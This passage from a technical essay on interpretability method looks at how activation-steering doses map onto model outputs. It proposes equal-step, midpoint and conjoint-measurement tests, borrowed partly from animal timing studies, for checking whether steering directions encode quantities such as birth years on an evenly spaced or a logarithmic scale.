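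Log-odds become more informative with several thresholds. For each of several years, such as 1910, 1920 and 1930, the experimenter can find the dose at which the model is equally likely to answer before or after that year. These crossing doses are the same whether one plots probabilities or log-odds, because a probability of one half is a log-odds of zero. If the crossing doses are evenly spaced, the model's median answer rises evenly with the dose. The median, like the expected value, still depends on the spread of the output distribution, so it helps to check that steered activations give about the same spread of answers as unedited ones at the same position.

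### Tokens that rise and then fall

The probability of a single answer is a poor measure of progress along a direction. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) prove that this probability usually rises to a peak and then declines in a simplified language model. Each context in the model has its own vector, a fixed matrix turns that vector into logits, and the trained model matches the probabilities in the data exactly. Concepts are separate groups of tokens, and a token is more likely after a context from its own group. The steering vector is the mean vector of contexts with the target concept minus the mean vector of other contexts.

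Adding α times this vector multiplies each token's probability by e^(αM(z)), before rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1. Here M(z) is the average log-probability of token z after contexts with the concept, minus its average after the other contexts. The logarithm of the token's probability then changes at the rate

M(z) − (the average of M over the current output distribution).

A token's probability rises while its M is above the average M. Steering shifts probability towards tokens with high M, which raises the average until it exceeds the M of every token except those with the highest M. The probabilities of tokens outside the target concept peak at lower doses than those of tokens inside it.

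Ordered answers behave the same way. If M(x) = x, the probability of 1910 peaks exactly when the expected answer is 1910, then falls as probability shifts to later years. In the table of digits, the probability of 7 peaks between the first and second steps, as the expected digit passes 7. A falling probability for one answer is therefore not evidence that steering has damaged the model.

According to a second theorem, the total probability of the target concept always rises with the dose, along a curve of the form tanh(ν(α)/2) with some constants added. This form alone does not make the curve a sigmoid, because any probability can be written as (1 + tanh(L/2))/2, where L is its log-odds. The curve is a true sigmoid only if ν(α) is close to a straight line. The slope of the log-odds is the average M among the concept's tokens minus the average M among all other tokens, and both averages can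 change with the dose. For the same reason, the log-odds between two groups of answers, such as all years before and after 1950, may curve even when the log-odds between any two single years are linear in the dose.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on 11 models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 8B, and on 12 concepts such as joy, evil and mathematics. Among the tokens most likely under very strong steering, most had probabilities that rose and fell as predicted, while a few had probabilities that kept rising. The curves for whole concepts were less regular. In the appendix, they describe the prediction of a sigmoid as "more often true than false", with the clearest failures in early layers. None of the concepts was a quantity with ordered values, so the tests support the account of how probabilities respond to steering but don't show whether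 equal distances along a direction stand for equal differences in a quantity.

### When a slope is not enough

Many steering studies reduce the whole curve to one number. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) uses a "steerability" score that Tan and colleagues introduced in 2024. The score is the slope of a straight line fitted to the average logit difference across questions at each of seven steering multipliers, from −1.5 to 1.5. The logit difference is the logit of the answer that shows the target behaviour minus the logit of the answer that doesn't.

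A slope can't show whether the points lie on a line. Because the multipliers are symmetric around zero, adding any multiple of the squared multiplier to the responses leaves this slope unchanged, so it also can't detect the simplest kind of bend. For example, responses of −1, 0 and 1 at multipliers of −1, 0 and 1 have a slope of 1, and so do responses of −0.5, 0 and 1.5, although the second increase is three times the first.

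An average can also hide questions that steering moves the wrong way. Braun steered Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of questions about behaviours such as preferring immediate rewards. Steering moved the logit difference the wrong way on about a third of the individual questions, and the share ranged from 3 to 50 per cent between datasets. If two questions move by 2 and another moves by −1, the average is 1, although no question moved by that amount. Changing the prompts used to build the steering vector didn't solve this, as none of seven types was clearly better than the rest. Steering was more reliable where the activation differences for individual questions pointed in similar directions, which an experimenter can check before steering.

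Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, shows how misleading a single summary can be. Pinto steered six models towards or away from refusing requests at a range of doses, in ordinary chat and in an agent setting where the model could call tools. If the response were proportional to the dose in both settings, the ratio of the two effects would be the same at every dose. For Llama-3.1-8B, the ratio ranged from 0.07 to 1.11, and in one Qwen2.5-7B experiment from 0.84 to 10.05. In all five cases that Pinto could score, the agent setting appeared to weaken steering at one dose and strengthen it at another.

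Pinto instead fits a four-parameter logistic curve, whose parameters are the lower and upper plateaus, the steepness and the midpoint. We can then compare the two settings by their midpoint doses, which for Llama are 4.8 in chat and 5.9 in the agent setting. These numbers also depend on the chosen curve. Another S-shaped function fitted better in four of the five cases, and switching functions changed the estimated distance between midpoints by up to a factor of three.

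A proportion of refusals has to level off at 0 and 1, so its failure to change in proportion to dose is expected and is not evidence about how a model encodes refusal. It does mean that neither the effect at one dose nor the slope over a narrow range can describe the whole curve. Pinto also notes that Tan and colleagues chose the logit difference partly because it responded linearly. Because of that choice, a linear response in the logit difference is weak evidence about the model.

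### What a judge adds to the curve

A judge's ratings may form only an ordinal scale. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours and had GPT-4.1 rate each response from 0 to 100. Each score was a probability-weighted average of the ratings the judge might have given. Ratings of the target behaviour generally rose at low strengths and then fell, while ratings of coherence and relevance fell steadily. At high strengths the text was too broken to show the behaviour, so the fall in behaviour ratings reflects the quality of the writing as much as the steered trait.

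They counted a rating as missing if the judge refused or put less than a quarter of its probability on numbers. If ratings are missing more often for broken text, the average at high doses covers only the more readable responses. The number of missing ratings at each dose should therefore appear beside the average.

A judge can also create a false rise in the curve. When Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered Gemma 3 1B towards "evil", the share of responses judged evil rose early, dipped and rose again. The early rise occurred because the judge counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil. Giving the judge a stricter prompt, with examples of what not to count, removed most of that early rise.

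Researchers who need a judge to rate a quantity should first calibrate the judge on unsteered texts with known values. For example, if the quantity is a narrator's age, the judge can rate texts by writers aged 20, 30, 40 and so on. The resulting curve converts ratings back into years. For birth years and populations, researchers can use the model's own probabilities instead of a judge.

### Layer normalisation

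Most language models rescale each activation to a standard length before a layer uses it, a step called layer normalisation. Suppose an activation has length 10 and is perpendicular to the steering direction. If we move it 10, 20 or 30 units along that direction and then rescale it to length 1, its position along the direction is 0.71, 0.89 or 0.95, so equally spaced doses give the next layer unequally spaced positions. Doses of 1, 2 and 3 units give positions of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.29, which are almost evenly spaced. Doses should therefore be small compared with the length of the activation, and the experimenter should also plot the response against the position after rescaling.

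Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that as the dose grows, the steering vector dominates the original activation and the output approaches a fixed distribution that doesn't depend on the prompt. Every output measure, including log-odds, therefore levels off at very large doses.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, found that the log-odds between two opposite answers in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B changed almost linearly at small doses, then bent and levelled off. They attribute the bend to activations leaving the region that the model learned to handle in training. Their formula multiplies a straight line by a factor that shrinks with distance from that region, and it fits most of their curves with an R² above 0.95. But the formula has up to nine adjustable parameters, and layer normalisation alone would produce a plateau, so the good fit doesn't show that their explanation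 is right.

### Choosing the doses

For a quantity, unedited inputs provide a unit and a range for the dose. The unit can be the distance between the average positions for two known values, such as 1900 and 1910, and the range can be the span between the positions for the lowest and highest values. Raw doses are not comparable between models. Pinto's largest doses ranged from 13 in one model to 4,096 in another. After the doses were divided by the typical length of each model's activations, the midpoints still differed by a factor of 22.

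Pinto requires at least five doses, with the largest at least four times the smallest and the curve's midpoint between them. Of 25 pairs of dose series from an earlier study, only one met this rule. Five doses are enough to locate the midpoint but too few to test the curve's shape, because a logistic curve with four parameters can pass close to almost any five points that rise steadily.

Near 0 or 1, a small change in probability can be a large change in log-odds. Raising the probability from 0.999 to 0.9999 adds 2.3 to the log-odds, about as much as raising it from 0.5 to 0.91. The experimenter should compute log-odds from the model's logits, since a few hundred sampled answers can't distinguish 0.999 from 0.9999. The experimenter should also choose questions on which the model starts out undecided.

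Several signs show that a dose has pushed the model out of its normal operating range:

- The candidate answers lose their share of the total probability. If two answers have probabilities of 0.0088 and 0.0012, their log-odds are about 2, the same as for 0.88 and 0.12, but 99 per cent of the time the model says something else. Xu and colleagues track this total separately, and it generally peaks close to zero dose.
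- The model predicts ordinary text much worse. In the simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, this loss grows with the square of the dose at first, so doubling a small dose should make it about four times as large. In real models it eventually levels off, by which point the output hardly depends on the prompt.
- Different prompts produce nearly the same output.
- Random vectors of the same length have as much effect as the steering vector.

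One of Pinto's experiments shows how a fitted midpoint can mislead without such a limit. In OLMo-2-7B in the agent setting, the measured refusal effect rose to 0.995 at a dose of 30 and fell to about zero at 43, where only 1 per cent of the responses were still coherent. The fitted curve fell with dose instead of rising, and its midpoint was at 37, between the two doses. This made the agent midpoint appear 20 units higher than the chat midpoint, but it was 3.6 units lower when midpoints were taken as the dose at which the measured effect first crossed the halfway level.

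Researchers should fix the limit before looking at the response curve, because the choice of limit can change the conclusion. With all of Pinto's doses, the estimated difference between midpoints for Llama-3.1-8B was 1.0 (95% interval 0.8 to 1.3). Without the doses above the limit, the estimate was 1.4 and the interval ran from just below zero to 1.6.

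## Comparing equal steps from different starting points

The central test of spacing is to apply the same dose to inputs with different values and check whether the expressed value always changes by the same amount. If positions along the direction are evenly spaced in the value, a dose that turns 10 into 20 should turn 100 into 110. If they are evenly spaced in the logarithm, it should turn 100 into 200. If the direction preserves only order, the dose should still raise the answer above 100, but we can't predict by how much.

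### The procedure

The experimenter first names the variable f in which the steps should be equal, such as the year or the logarithm of a population. Let y(x, d) be the model's answer after a dose d to an input that expresses x. The steps are equal in f if

f(y(x, d)) − f(y(x, 0)) = kd

with the same constant k for every starting point x. Subtracting the unedited answer, y(x, 0), instead of the true value allows for mistakes that the model makes without steering.

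For birth years, the test could run as follows:

1. Choose at least four starting years across the range, such as 1820, 1860, 1900 and 1940, far enough from the ends that no dose carries an activation beyond the positions of real people.
2. Collect many people for each starting year, none of whom helped to fit the direction or choose the layer.
3. Add the same set of doses to each person's activation at one layer and one token, including a dose of zero and doses in both directions.
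4. Convert each answer to f and subtract the converted unedited answer for the same person.
5. Compare the changes across starting years, one dose at a time.

Adding a fixed vector to each person's activation works better here than moving every activation to a fixed position. Activations for people with the same birth year have different positions along the direction, so moving them all to one position would mean steps of different lengths.

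If the changes differ between starting years, plotting the answers against the final position helps show why. If the curves from different starting years coincide but bend, the code is evenly spaced in some other variable. If the curves don't coincide, position alone does not determine the answer.

The equal-step test can succeed even when the steps are smaller than the encoding curve predicts. Suppose a dose worth 50 years on that curve moves the answer for Alan Turing only from 1912 to 1932, and the answer for someone born in 1850 only to 1870. Both answers move by 20 years, so the test succeeds. The experimenter should therefore check that k is constant and also compare its size with the slope that the encoding curve predicts.

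### Half steps, midpoints and matched steps

Another check is whether two half steps equal one whole step. Adding both half steps to the same activation is the same operation as adding the whole step once, so that version of the check can't fail. Two other versions are better.

The first test compares the effects of the two halves of a dose. If a full dose turns 10 into 20, half of it should give 15 if the code is evenly spaced, or 14.1, the geometric mean of 10 and 20, if it is logarithmic. This is a weak test of the spacing when the step is small.

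In the second check, the experimenter applies half the dose to an input expressing 10, records the answer y₁, applies half the dose to a fresh input expressing y₁, and compares the result with that of one whole dose from 10. Any fixed code g passes this check if the response curve r is its inverse. The first half step gives y₁ = r(g(10) + d/2), so g(y₁) = g(10) + d/2. The second half step then gives r(g(10) + d), which is also the answer after one whole step. The check therefore can't show how g spaces values, but it can detect a response that depends on the size of the edit. If layer normalisation flattens the effect of large doses, two half steps change the answer more than one whole step does, even though the equal-step test may still succeed at every dose.

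The midpoint check moves an activation halfway between the averages for two known values. If those values are 10 and 1,000, the answer should be 505 on an evenly spaced code and 100 on a logarithmic one. Approaching the midpoint from both ends helps when steering falls short. If steering moves the answer only 40 per cent of the way, as in Turing's case, an evenly spaced code gives 208 from below and 802 from above, which have an ordinary average of 505. A logarithmic code gives 25 and 398, which have a geometric mean of 100. An experimenter who started only from 10 would see 208 or 25 and might reject both codes.

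The last check is whether steps that match at one starting point also match at others. Suppose a dose p in one sentence template and a dose q in another both turn 10 into 20. The experimenter then applies each dose in its own template, starting from 100. If the two templates encode the quantity in the same way, the answers should agree, whether both are 110 or both are 200. If one is 110 and the other is 200, the spacing depends on the template, and the two may share only the order of values. The same method can compare two candidate directions. It doesn't require a named variable, and it still works if the output measure is nonlinear, because two equal answers stay equal under any transformation.

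The table lists the predictions for a dose that turns 10 into 20, along with those for the midpoint.

| Test | Even in the value | Even in the square root | Even in the logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dose applied at 100 | 110 | 128 | 200 |
| The dose applied at 1,000 | 1,010 | 1,085 | 2,000 |
| Half the dose applied at 10 | 15 | 14.6 | 14.1 |
| Halfway between 10 and 1,000 | 505 | 302.5 | 100 |

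If the direction encodes only order, the first three answers only have to exceed their starting values, and the last can be anything between 10 and 1,000. The half step from 10 barely separates the three codes, while the same step from 1,000 separates the outer two by almost 1,000. Testing widely separated starting points is therefore a better use of compute than testing many small steps from one.

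### Why comparisons are a weaker test

A model needs only the order of two people's positions along the direction to determine which of them was born first. Any increasing code preserves that order, so the same rule can compare birth dates perfectly whether the code is evenly spaced or logarithmic.

The pattern of errors also does little to distinguish a logarithmic scale from an evenly spaced one. In *Numerical Subtraction in the Pigeon*, Brannon, Wusthoff and colleagues discuss why people and animals find it harder to tell 12 from 13 than 2 from 3. On a logarithmic scale with constant noise, the gap between 12 and 13 is 0.08 and the gap between 2 and 3 is 0.41 (in natural logarithms), so the second pair is about five times easier to separate. On an evenly spaced scale, both gaps are 1. But if the noise grows in proportion to the number, dividing each gap by the average of its pair gives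 0.08 and 0.40, which is nearly the same prediction. A language model that makes more mistakes with large numbers could likewise have either scale.

Questions about durations and sums require more. Suppose later layers calculated the time between two events by subtracting one position from the other and multiplying the gap by a constant. This would work for any pair of years if the years were evenly spaced. If each year's position were instead the natural logarithm of its distance from 2025, the gap would be 0.17 between 1900 and 1920 and 0.37 between 1960 and 1980. A constant that gave the correct 20 years for the first pair would give 42 years for the second.

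An experimenter can also ask which of two pairs is further apart, without requesting a number. The answer can help distinguish a logarithmic code from an evenly spaced one. In an example from Birnbaum (1980), 4/1 is greater than 7/3, but 4 − 1 is less than 7 − 3, so 1 and 4 are further apart than 3 and 7 on a logarithmic code and closer together on an evenly spaced one. The two numbers in each pair have to vary independently, because if one stays fixed, ratios and differences rise together.

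Asking for a difference does not guarantee that the respondent computes one. Birnbaum discussed experiments in which people judged "ratios" in one condition and "differences" in another. Several studies that varied the two members of each pair independently had concluded that both sets of judgements put the pairs in the same order, but people who used both operations would have produced two different orders. A model asked for a difference may also be computing something else, so an experimenter should check the order of its answers over a full grid of pairs before using them to infer spacing.

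### Animals that had to subtract

Experiments on animals show how much the choice of task can matter. When animals judge whether a signal is closer to a short reference or a long one, they typically choose each equally often when the signal is near the geometric mean of the two, according to *Effect of Environmental Enrichment on the Brain and on Learning and Cognition*. This result fits either scale, as do people's judgements of duration.

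John Gibbon and Russell Church designed their time-left experiment (1981) to require a subtraction. Gallistel explains its logic in *Can a Decay Process Explain the Timing of Conditioned Responses?* An animal can work for food on either of two sides. On the standard side, the delay before the food is always S. On the other side, the delay starts at C, which is longer than S, and shrinks to C − E after time E has elapsed in the trial. The animal should begin on the standard side and switch once C − E falls below S.

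If the animal's internal scale is evenly spaced in time, the switch comes when C − E = S, so E = C − S. If the internal scale is logarithmic and the animal subtracts one internal quantity from the other, it switches when

log C − log E = log S,

so E = C/S. Subtracting logarithms amounts to dividing the times, and the switch therefore depends only on the ratio of C to S. With delays of 60 and 30 seconds, an evenly spaced scale predicts a switch at 30 seconds. Doubling both delays, to 120 and 60 seconds, moves the predicted switch to 60 seconds. On the logarithmic scale, the doubling should make no difference. Gibbon and Church found that the switching time rose linearly with the delays when their ratio stayed fixed, which rules out the subtraction of logarithms.

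The design is strong because, under the rival hypothesis, multiplying both delays by the same factor would not change the switching time. The experimenters only had to show that it did change. They did not have to show that it was exactly C − S, or know the unit of the animal's internal scale.

Brannon and colleagues adapted the design to numbers. Four pigeons pecked a central key to produce flashes of light, then chose between two side keys. One required a fixed number of further flashes, S, before the bird could eat. The other required I − T, where I was an initial requirement and T was the number of flashes so far. The number of pecks per flash varied unpredictably, which let the researchers separate the number of flashes from the time the bird had spent pecking. They used requirements (I and S) of 8 and 4, then 12 and 6, then 8 and 4 again, and finally 6 and 3. If the birds' scale for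 number were logarithmic, the value of T at which a bird had no preference should have been the same throughout, since I was always twice S. For all four birds, it instead rose and fell with the requirements.

The birds in this experiment could have learned which numbers of flashes favoured which key in each condition, without subtracting anything. They practised each set of requirements for at least ten sessions with food as feedback, and the results come from the last five. *Symbol addition by monkeys provides evidence for normalized quantity coding* (2014) addresses this possibility with a transfer test. Rhesus monkeys learned 26 symbols for rewards of 0 to 25 drops, combined the amounts that pairs of symbols stood for, and then did the same with a new set of symbols. An experimenter can similarly avoid this weakness in a language model by steering an activation, since the model is unlikely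 to have memorised an answer for it.

A more general objection comes from the psychologists John Staddon and Jennifer Higa, who proposed that the nervous system may encode time nonlinearly, with another mechanism correcting for this before the animal makes a choice. Gallistel replies that behaviour can reveal a scale only where one quantity combines with another. If he is right, the time-left result shows that the scale is evenly spaced where the animal works out the remaining time, but not whether it is evenly spaced elsewhere in the brain.

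The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, who defends a logarithmic scale for number, answered the pigeon experiment in the commentary *Subtracting pigeons* (2001). Dehaene (2003) holds that the two scales predict essentially the same behaviour and that, with one possible exception, behaviour alone could hardly distinguish them. Dehaene (2007) describes how a logarithmic scale could still support correct subtraction. A network would have to undo the compression, subtract, and then place the result at the right point on the logarithmic scale. Dehaene argues that simple neural networks can learn this computation.

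The later layers of a language model can likewise undo a compression. But an experimenter can steer at each layer, which Gibbon and Church could not do with their animals. If a steering step of fixed size multiplies the answer by a constant factor at layer 10 and adds a constant amount to it at layer 20, the model has probably converted a logarithmic scale into a linear one between those layers.

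Calculation can also introduce errors. Dehaene and Koleen McCrink showed adults sets of dots joining or leaving other sets and asked whether the final number was right. The participants slightly overestimated the sums and clearly underestimated the differences. If a language model has a similar bias, unequal steps in a subtraction task might come from the subtraction rather than the spacing. Running the equal-step test with both a direct question ("In what year was this person born?") and a duration question would help separate these causes.

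### Balancing one operand against another

With sums, an experimenter can run a test without measuring the size of any change in the output. The idea comes from the theory of conjoint measurement, which R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey published in 1964. They showed that when two factors act together, knowing only which combinations have the greater effect can be enough to put each factor on an interval scale.

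Consider a prompt that asks for a + b, starting with 10 + 50. The experimenter finds the dose that lowers b from 50 to 40 and keeps it as a fixed unit. The procedure is then:

1. Apply the unit dose to b, so that the answer falls from 60 to 50.
2. Raise the activation for a along the direction until the answer returns to 60, and record the new position of a.
3. Keep a at that position and remove the dose from b. The answer should now be 70.
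4. Apply the unit dose to b again, raise a until the answer returns to 70, and record its position.
5. Repeat until a reaches the end of the range.

Each recorded step in a balanced the same step in b, so all the recorded steps change the sum by the same amount. Measurement theorists call such a series a standard sequence. If the model adds correctly, the recorded positions correspond to 10, 20, 30 and 40. On an evenly spaced code, they are equally far apart. On a base-10 logarithmic code, they are at 1, 1.30, 1.48 and 1.60, so the gaps shrink from 0.30 to 0.18 and then to 0.12. The experimenter only has to detect when the answer returns to its starting value, so nonlinearity in the output measure can't distort the result.

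The same reasoning gives a formula for small steps. Suppose both operands have the code g. Raising a by a small amount takes a dose of g′(a) times that amount, and lowering b by the same amount takes a dose of g′(b) times it. The ratio of the second dose to the first is g′(b)/g′(a), which is 1 everywhere on an evenly spaced code and a/b on a logarithmic one. At 10 + 100, balancing a dose on the 10 would take only a tenth as much on the 100. (If the two operands have different units along their directions, an evenly spaced code gives a constant other than 1.)

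An additive account also has to pass a consistency check. Suppose a has three positions, a₁, a₂ and a₃, and b has three, b₁, b₂ and b₃. If a₁ with b₂ gives the same answer as a₂ with b₁, and a₂ with b₃ gives the same answer as a₃ with b₂, then a₁ with b₃ must give the same answer as a₃ with b₁. For example, if the a's are 10, 20 and 40 and the b's are 5, 15 and 35, the first two pairs of sums match at 25 and 55, and the third matches at 45. If steered positions failed this check by more than the noise, we couldn't give each position a fixed contribution to the answer.

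A model that multiplied would also pass the check, because logarithms turn a product into a sum, so passing does not show that the model adds. The experimenter can therefore repeat the procedure with a × b. If the two prompts differ only from the operator onward, a model that reads from left to right has the same activation at a for both. Equal steps in a product are equal ratios, so the second sequence might run 10, 20, 40, 80. An evenly spaced code should give equal gaps for sums and doubling gaps for products, while a logarithmic code should give shrinking gaps for sums and equal gaps for products. If the gaps are equal in both tasks, a single fixed code cannot explain them.

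The test requires a model that uses each operand as a single number, and some models do not seem to. In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu and colleagues asked Mistral-7B for 5678 + 1234 and replaced activations at layer 8 with those from 9999 + 1234, one digit at a time. Replacing the activation at the 5 raised the answer by 4,000, as if the first number had become 9678. Replacing those at the 6, 7 and 8 raised it by 300, 20 and 1, respectively.

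The last result matters most for choosing which token to steer. A probe can read the approximate value of the whole number at its final digit, so the replacement activation encoded 9999. Yet the model answered as if only the final digit had changed. Steering along the "number" direction at that token would therefore test a value that the model stores there but does not use for the sum. A model that takes each operand as a single token is a safer choice.

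### Two steering experiments with numbers

Zhu and colleagues also steered along a number direction. Their dataset consists of additions with numbers of two to ten digits, and their main probes are ridge regressions that predict a number's base-2 logarithm. Probes with a hidden layer predicted it no better. The word "linearly" in the paper's title therefore means that a linear probe can predict the logarithm about as well as a nonlinear one, not that positions are evenly spaced in the value. The linear probes were imprecise, with fewer than half of their predictions within 1 per cent of the true number at any layer.

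For the steering experiment, they used 1,000 additions of four-digit numbers in Mistral-7B. They took the probe for the model's own answer at the last input token, scaled its direction to a length of 2, and added it at six neighbouring layers for every generated token. They counted any answer larger than the original as a success. The success rate peaked at 73 per cent for layers 14 to 19, far above the rate when they added a vector along the activation itself. Steering at earlier layers produced gibberish, and steering at later layers left the answer unchanged.

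This tests order, using one dose. In the printed example, steering at layers 14 to 19 changed the answer to 2936 + 3519 from 6,455 to 12,515, an increase of 6,060 or a factor of 1.94. One starting point can't show whether the difference or the ratio stays constant. The steps would be equal in the value if the same dose turned 3,000 into 9,060, and equal in the logarithm if it turned 3,000 into about 5,820. The 1,000 questions had sums from about 2,000 to 20,000, so plotting the new answers against the old ones would give a rough equal-step test. Repeated edits at several layers and tokens can add up differently for different answers, which is why the test would be rough.

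Zhu and colleagues also tried a calibrated dose, which should be more useful. They added a vector chosen to raise the probe's reading by a set amount, but the model still gave its original answer. They suggest that adding the vector moved the activation out of the region where it was valid. Another possibility is that the dose was too small. The distance needed to raise a probe's reading by a given amount is that amount divided by the length of the probe's weight vector, so when the weights are large, a tiny move changes the reading a lot. Comparing this distance with the gap between the average activations for two known answers would show whether the dose was too small.

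In *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024) asked instruction-tuned versions of Llama3-8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B comparison questions, such as whether Cristiano was born before Messi. Using partial least squares with five components, they predicted birth years, death years and latitudes from the activations with an R² above 0.8. They then moved the second person's activation along the first component and counted how many yes-or-no answers changed.

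For birth and death years in Llama, the direction clearly changed more answers than a random vector did, and the effect disappeared after about the first half of the layers. The difference was smaller for latitude, but Llama answered only 56 per cent of the latitude questions correctly even with the best prompt, so there was little reliable behaviour to disrupt. Mistral and Qwen gave similar results for birth years.

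These results support the claim that the models use the direction, or something close to it, when they compare dates. They are not evidence about spacing, and are only weak evidence about order, because the measure counts every changed answer, including one that changes the wrong way. For example, it would count an effect if moving Messi's birth year later made the model stop saying that Cristiano was born first. El-Shangiti and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not fully explore how dose size affects the results.

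With a finer set of doses, the same questions could test spacing. For each pair of people, the experimenter would find the smallest dose that reverses the answer. Answering still requires only the order of the two birth years, but the size of this dose measures the distance between them along the direction. If the years are evenly spaced, moving someone born in 1900 past someone born in 1920 takes the same dose as moving someone born in 1960 past someone born in 1980. If position along the direction instead follows the logarithm of the number of years before 2025, the second reversal takes 2.1 times the dose of the first.

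Neither team ran an equal-step, half-step, midpoint or two-operand test. Heinzerling and Inui came closer because they steered entities with different starting values. They never compared the size of the changes across entities, though their raw answers could support an equal-step test.

### Deciding whether the steps are equal

The simplest analysis is a regression of f(answer) on the dose, the starting value and their product, with a separate baseline for each person. The coefficient of the product, called the dose-by-start interaction, is zero if a dose has the same effect on f(answer) at every starting point. Suppose the code is logarithmic and the dose doubles the value. From starts of 10 and 100, the dose adds 10 and 100 to the value, which is a large interaction, but it adds 0.30 to the base-10 logarithm both times, so the logarithms show no interaction. If the code is evenly spaced,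 a dose that adds 10 to both values adds 0.30 and 0.04 to their logarithms, so only the logarithms show an interaction. The interaction is therefore evidence for or against a particular f, and the result for every rival f is worth reporting.

A single interaction coefficient can miss an uneven response. If a dose moves the answer by 6 years at 1820, 14 at 1880 and 6 at 1940, the effect has no overall trend with the starting year, and the coefficient is zero. Estimating the effect separately at each starting point avoids this.

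Each person counts as only one independent observation, even when tested at eighty doses, because all the answers share that person's peculiarities. Repeating a run adds nothing if the model always prints its most likely answer. A simple way to get valid confidence intervals is to resample whole people, with all their doses, and recalculate the effects each time.

A second analysis compares a straight line with a monotone fit, which can take any shape as long as it never falls. For example, in Heinzerling and Inui's results for Karl Popper along the fifth component, the answers never fall as the dose rises, so a monotone fit has no error. The best straight line accounts for 85 per cent of the variance, but its typical error is 19 years, and just below a dose of zero its prediction is 33 years too late.

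A monotone curve can always fit the same data at least as well as a rising straight line, so the comparison has to use people left out of both fits. If the line predicts their answers about as well as the curve does, equal spacing is a reasonable description. If the curve does clearly better, f is probably the wrong variable, or the direction has no stable spacing.

In both analyses, failing to find a difference is not enough to show equality. Brannon and colleagues report that the pigeons' indifference points rose with S and that the fitted lines had intercepts "not significantly different from zero", which they interpret as proportionality. But each bird's line was fitted to only four points, so the test could easily have missed a nonzero intercept. The positive slopes are stronger evidence, because a logarithmic scale predicted slopes of zero.

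To show that steps are equal, the experimenter has to set a tolerance in advance and show that the difference lies within it. The usual test calculates a 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference and accepts equality only if the whole interval is within the tolerance. Suppose the tolerance is 2 years either way, and the effect of a step that should add 10 years differs by 1.3 years between two starting points. If the standard error is 1.5, the interval runs from −1.2 to 3.8, so the difference is not statistically significant, but the experimenter has not shown equality either. If the standard error is 0.4, the interval runs from 0.6 to 2.0, just within the tolerance, and the steps count as equal even though the difference is statistically significant.

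The limit should be smaller than the difference in effects that a rival code would produce. If position follows the logarithm of the distance from 2025, a dose that turns 1900 into 1910 turns 1960 into 1965.2. These effects differ by 4.8 years, so this code would count as equally spaced under a limit of 5 years but not under a limit of 2. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 5 years and the steps are equal, about 135 people at each starting point would give a 90 per cent chance of meeting the 2-year limit.

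The half-step and midpoint checks each need their own limit, expressed in the same variable f. If the experimenter will claim equal spacing only when every check meets its limit, the limits don't need to be stricter to account for the number of checks, because an extra check can only make the claim harder to establish. But if the experimenter tries several variables, layers or directions and reports the one that passes, each attempt adds another chance of passing by luck, so the final test needs people not used in the earlier attempts.

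## Taking equal steps along a curved path

The equal-step test adds the same vector to every activation, whatever value the input expresses. This makes sense only if the average activations for the different values lie roughly along a straight line. If they lie on a curve, the vector that leads from the average for the year 1900 to the average for 1910 may move a 1980 activation off the curve. The experimenter can instead fit a curve through the averages, move activations along it, and test whether equal arc lengths (distances along the curve) stand for equal differences in the variable.

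### How a straight step leaves the curve

Tiblias and colleagues found that a semicircle fitted events of the twentieth century better than a straight line did. Suppose the semicircle has a radius of 1 and the years from 1900 to 2000 are evenly spaced along it, so consecutive years are 0.031 apart along the arc. A straight line between two years a decade apart stays within 0.012 of the arc and is only 0.4 per cent shorter. Between years half a century apart, the line is up to 0.29 from the arc and is 10 per cent shorter. The line from 1900 to 2000 passes through the centre of the circle, which is a full radius away from every year.

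Points on the first half of that last line are closest to the average activation for 1900, and points on the second half are closest to the average for 2000. If the later layers gave the year whose average activation was closest, the answer would stay at 1900 until halfway and then jump to 2000. A jump under straight steering can therefore occur even when years are evenly spaced along a curve, so it is not by itself evidence of discrete states.

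Some quantities may not need a curve. *Curveball Steering* (2026), which tests another method of moving activations along curved paths, found that curvature differs between concepts and that curved paths help most when curvature is high. A quick check is to divide the straight distance between the two end averages by the sum of the distances between neighbouring averages. If the ratio is near 1, a straight direction is enough.

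### Fitting the curve and measuring along it

The usual method has five steps:

1. Average the activations for each value and project the averages onto a few dozen principal components.
2. Give each average a coordinate u, such as its place in the list of values.
3. Fit a cubic spline, a chain of cubic polynomials that join smoothly, to each component as a function of u. For weekdays, the two ends of the spline have to meet.
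4. Cut the curve into many short pieces and add up their lengths to get the arc length at each u.
5. Choose points at equal arc lengths and steer to each of them in turn.

One can steer by replacing the activation with the target point on the curve. Gupta and colleagues, who retested the weekday curve at earlier layers, instead subtract the average activation for the input's day and add the target point. Each activation then keeps its deviation from the average, as it does when one adds a fixed vector along a straight direction.

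Experimenters can easily skip the fourth step and take equal steps in u instead. If they assigned u evenly by label, these steps match equal steps in the label by construction, so they can't reveal uneven spacing. Suppose the averages for 1900, 1910 and 1920 have coordinates 0, 1 and 2 but lie at arc lengths 0, 1.7 and 2. Two equal steps in u bring the activation to the averages for 1910 and 1920, and if the model answers correctly there, the spacing looks even. The first of two equal steps in arc length stops at 1, where the answer should be about 1906 rather than 1910, which reveals the uneven spacing.

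An invertible affine change of coordinates keeps equal steps along a straight line equal, but it can stretch different parts of a curve by different factors. A finding about arc length therefore needs a reason for the chosen coordinates, or at least a check that it holds in other reasonable coordinates.

Noise is another problem, because errors in the averages lengthen every gap and make the gaps look more equal than they are. Suppose two gaps have true lengths of 1 and 3, and noise adds an error of length 3 at right angles to each. The measured gaps are √(1 + 9) = 3.2 and √(9 + 9) = 4.2, so the second looks only a third longer than the first. To correct for this, one can split the prompts for each value into two halves and calculate the vector between neighbouring averages separately in each half. The dot product of the two vectors equals the true squared gap on average, because the errors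 in the two halves are independent.

### Weekdays, months, letters and ages

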